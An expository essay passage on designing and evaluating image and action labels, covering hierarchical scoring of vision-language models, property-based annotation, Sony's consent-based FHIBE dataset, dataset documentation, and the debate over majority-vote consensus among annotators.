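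Exact-match accuracy gives no credit for that answer. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, score it by comparing paths through the hierarchy. Let A be the set containing the model's answer and every category above it, and B the same set for the correct label. For one picture,

$$hP = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad hR = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

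Hierarchical precision (hP) falls when the answer contains something wrong, and hierarchical recall (hR) falls when it leaves something out. The researchers average each over all the pictures and combine them as

$$hF = \frac{2 \cdot hP \cdot hR}{hP + hR}$$

Suppose the path to the correct label runs from "action" to "preparing food" to "peeling" to "peeling a carrot".

| Answer | hP | hR | hF |
|---|---|---|---|
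| Peeling a carrot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peeling | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Peeling a potato | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Preparing food | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The formula therefore gives the wrong vegetable a higher score than a true but vague answer. Similarly, in one of the researchers' own examples, a model that mistakes Stirling Castle for a French château scores 0.83 on both measures, because the two castles share most of their path. The combined score is useful for comparing models that answer at different levels of detail, but hP matters more where a wrong answer does harm.

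Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on photographs of plants and animals from a set covering 10,000 species. GPT-4 gave the exact species 14.4% of the time and LLaVA, a small open model, 0.4%. They scored almost the same on hF, at 0.451 and 0.447, and another small model, Qwen-VL-Chat, scored highest at 0.457. LLaVA's answers were mostly vague, while GPT-4 was more specific but also made more specific mistakes.

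I would not put much weight on these rankings. Software first had to match each free answer to a place in the hierarchy, and the best method chose the right place for only 47.1% of 416 hand-checked answers. The supplement to *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models* gives examples of the errors: a model that said only "bird" for a Hutton's vireo received credit for "perching birds", while one that correctly said "strawberry poison frog" received credit only for "animals". The supplement also reports a lower hP than hR for every model on the species photographs. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues state that this cannot happen when the correct label is always at the bottom of the hierarchy, as a species is, so the published figures probably contain a mistake.

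For objects other than plants and animals, the researchers took their hierarchy from Wikidata, where one category can have several parents. They kept the longest path to the top and broke ties at random. Actions would constantly raise this problem, since peeling a carrot is a way of both preparing food and removing something. A hierarchy also cannot reconcile labels that reflect different points of view, such as "toast" and "dessert".

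### Describing what is visible

Annotators may apply a name differently because they picture different things when they read it. In the Open Images dataset, for example, a live bear, a toy, a cartoon and apparently a person in a costume all have the label "brown bear". Diao and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties*, take this example as a reason to ask annotators about visible features instead of names. Their method has four steps:

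1. The designers arrange the categories in a hierarchy and define each by what it shares with its parent and what sets it apart. A goldfinch is a finch with a crimson face and yellow-and-black wings.
2. They give each category a unique number, so that a word with two meanings cannot cause confusion.
3. Software finds the objects in each picture and crops the picture so that it shows one of them.
4. An annotator answers questions about visible features, starting at the top of the hierarchy and moving down until no narrower category fits.

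To test the method, the researchers gave annotators the same images with names only, with names in a hierarchy, or with visible features in a hierarchy. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The agreement figures are for tasks of 50 images.

| What annotators saw | Agreement (alpha) | Minutes per task | Pay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.912 | 4.12 | £1.00 |
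| Names in a hierarchy | 0.937 | 5.08 | £1.50 |
| Visible features in a hierarchy | 0.974 | 5.47 | £1.50 |

The full method took a third longer and cost 50% more. The gain in agreement is hard to interpret, because when Diao and Giunchiglia used the full method on all 1,200 of their images, alpha was 0.934, slightly below the figure for names in a hierarchy in the small test. The methods may therefore differ no more than two runs of the same method do. Agreement was also high from the start, because the collection had only 12 categories of bird, vehicle and musical instrument, and the researchers preferred clear pictures of single objects.

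They also report an earlier comparison of eight image classifiers, in which models trained on property-based labels were 4.5 to 13.9 points more accurate than those trained on names. Each model seems to have been tested against labels made by the same method as its training labels. If so, some of the gain may come from cleaner test labels.

Annotators using this method can agree on a wrong definition. For example, young goldfinches have no crimson face, so careful annotators following a rule that requires one would reject them every time. However, the method let annotators stop early when no narrow category fitted, which they did in 153 of 3,600 judgements.

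Describing labels by their visible features should suit actions fairly well, because an annotator can check whether someone "takes the skin off with a blade". It doesn't help with a label such as "snob", but trying to list the visible features of a snob would show the designer why the category should be removed.

### Labels from the people in the picture

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) relies on the people in its photographs to report what they were doing. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, taken with the consent of everyone recognisable in them. People sent in pictures of themselves and reported their age, pronouns and ancestry. They described their actions by choosing from lists of 16 body poses, 14 kinds of interaction with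 other people and 33 with objects. If nothing on a list fitted, they could type their own answer, which the published dataset records as "Not Listed".

According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet*, which Sony AI published with the dataset, annotators labelled only observable physical attributes. Professional annotators did the work that benefits from consistency, such as outlining bodies. Checkers were not allowed to check pronouns, but they could disagree with a person's own answer about something visible, such as hair type, in which case the dataset keeps both answers.

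Xiang and colleagues used the labels to find out why models fail. Face-verification models, which judge whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use "she", and the researchers traced this to the more varied hairstyles in that group. One person detector did better on darker skin, the opposite of what an older dataset had shown, but the difference disappeared among pictures in which most of the body was visible. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of the people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she".

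Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and discarded nearly two thirds of them, often because of poor quality or faulty consent forms. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 for each picture kept, not counting the time of the 25 staff who worked on the dataset.

Paying people also attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 pictures that might have shown somebody other than the sender. They then searched online by hand for 400 of the remaining people, found 14, and removed those too. A sender who lies about being in the picture may also lie about age or ancestry, and vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit.

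The list still influences self-reported labels. Sony wrote the pose and interaction labels, and had to add examples because its vendors found some ambiguous. Participants had to pass a short English test. The photographs are also more uniform than pictures from the web, with people mostly in the centre, and many models scored higher on them.

A label can be accurate and still be poor for training. For example, a model trained to predict people's pronouns from photographs would mostly learn to associate pronouns with hair, even if every label were correct. FHIBE's labels suit its purpose of comparing how well systems work for different people.

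### Choosing annotators and recording who they were

FHIBE gives each annotator an anonymous number and attaches it to every label they made or checked. It also includes annotators' age, pronouns and ancestry if they agreed to share them, and keeps individual answers where several people did the same task. The numbers may be more useful than the demographic details, because groups of annotators differ only modestly on average, but one person can have lasting habits, like the mouse researchers who marked attacks generously. Users can look for those habits only if they know which labels came from the same person.

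Several research groups have proposed standard forms for describing a dataset. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, compared six of these proposals and applications. Five covered who was involved, but most left out the decisions that shape a label scheme. Only two covered the instructions to annotators, only one covered how the makers settled disagreements, and only one covered why they chose those categories.

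The researchers also interviewed 30 data workers and computer vision practitioners, some of them at the annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia where clients made the final decisions on labels. They identified four obstacles to better documentation: many parties share the work, want documentation for different purposes, see it as a burden, and can find it hard to understand. A form with the question "who created this dataset?" would not show that a client had overruled the annotators.

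Detailed records of how a dataset was annotated can help its users avoid errors. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues imagine a team that lets annotators adjust the contrast of scientific images to see them better. In a noisy image, the annotators may then mistake background for part of an object. Users who know about the adjustment can leave out the noisy images, which might otherwise lead them to report a structure that does not exist.

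The right annotators depend on the question. Identifying a snake takes a specialist, and agreement among ten non-specialists cannot replace that expertise. Judging whether a gesture is rude takes people who use the gesture, and enough of them to show how much their views differ.

### The argument over consensus

Munir, Mah and colleagues reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 in *The Consensus Trap* (February 2026). They argue that the field treats disagreement between annotators as noise when much of it reflects real differences in experience, and that majority voting erases the views of minorities. Seeking high agreement scores can encourage teams to exclude these views, because they can raise the scores by removing annotators who differ.

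Voting can make a minority's label much less common. Suppose 20% of annotators belong to a group whose members all find a picture insulting, and nobody else does. If five random annotators vote, the label "insulting" wins only about 6% of the time.

Munir and colleagues cite a study in which changing the make-up of a "jury" of annotators changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. They recommend recording the spread of annotators' answers and their reasons, letting annotators help write the guidelines, and giving experts from the affected community the final say over automatic labels.

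Munir and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns hate speech, safety and offence, where a person's reaction is part of what the label measures. It does not show that majority voting silences anyone when the question is whether a photograph contains a suspension bridge. Their claim that the right label is a spread of answers is about subjective topics, such as toxicity and identity. The review also covers only English-language conferences, not journals, so practice in medicine or mapping may differ from what it describes.

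The opposing argument is that some systems need a single definition. Munir and colleagues report that many AI teams resist diverse annotators because they fear that subjective labels would make results impossible to reproduce. This fear has a basis, since a regulator cannot compare the error rates of two fall detectors if only one counts a person sitting on a kerb. Estimates of the world's forest area differ by millions of square kilometres, partly because they use different definitions of forest. A self-driving car approaching someone in the road must also take a single action, however many ways there are to describe that person.

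The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of disagreement. The people responsible for a system can settle whether sitting on a kerb counts as a fall by writing a rule once. A written rule can't settle whether a blurred figure is sitting or has collapsed, because that disagreement is about what the picture shows. Discarding disagreements of this second kind can make a system less safe.

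Suppose a missed fall is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability of a fall, an alert is worth sending when the expected harm of staying silent, 9p, is greater than the expected harm of a false alarm, 1 − p, which is when p is above 10%. If three out of ten annotators see a fall in a clip, a majority vote labels it "no fall". A model trained on majority votes learns to give such clips a probability near zero and sends no alert. A model trained on the share of annotators who saw a fall gives them about 30% and sends one. That share is not exactly the probability that somebody fell, so the developers would still need to check it against what actually happened.

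### Matching the scheme to its purpose

For a fixed safety task, the designer should start from what the system will do. If a car brakes for anything that might move into its path, perfectly distinguishing a pedestrian from a person pushing a bicycle matters less than having a category that reliably covers both. The list of labels can be short, with a written rule for borderline cases and an option for objects that fit no category. Several people should label the ambiguous examples, and the team should keep their answers. Rare, dangerous cases need their own test scores, because an average will hide poor results on them.

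A general model has no single use, so its makers cannot know which distinctions will matter. Free descriptions suit it better than a closed list of labels, especially if several people in different places describe each clip and their original words are kept. Describers still leave things out, so the makers also need training clips labelled as not showing a given action. For testing, they can accept several answers per clip and report wrong answers separately from those that are only vague.

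Scientific measurement requires a definition that other laboratories can apply, and consistency over time matters more than having many categories. If a category depends on a threshold, it is better to store the underlying quantity, such as the percentage of tree cover or the length of a chase. Researchers can also have a second person label part of the data and repeat the analysis with those labels. For example, if a difference in how often two groups of mice attack disappears with the second set of labels, it depended on the first annotator's idea of an attack.

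When a label is a judgement about a person, the designer first has to decide whether to collect it at all. Identity is best reported by the person concerned, and is better used to check a system than to train it to guess. If the label records a reaction, such as whether a picture is demeaning, the designer needs answers from the people it depicts as well as from others, and should store each answer separately. Designers should leave out income, honesty and criminality, because strangers cannot judge them from a face, however many are asked.
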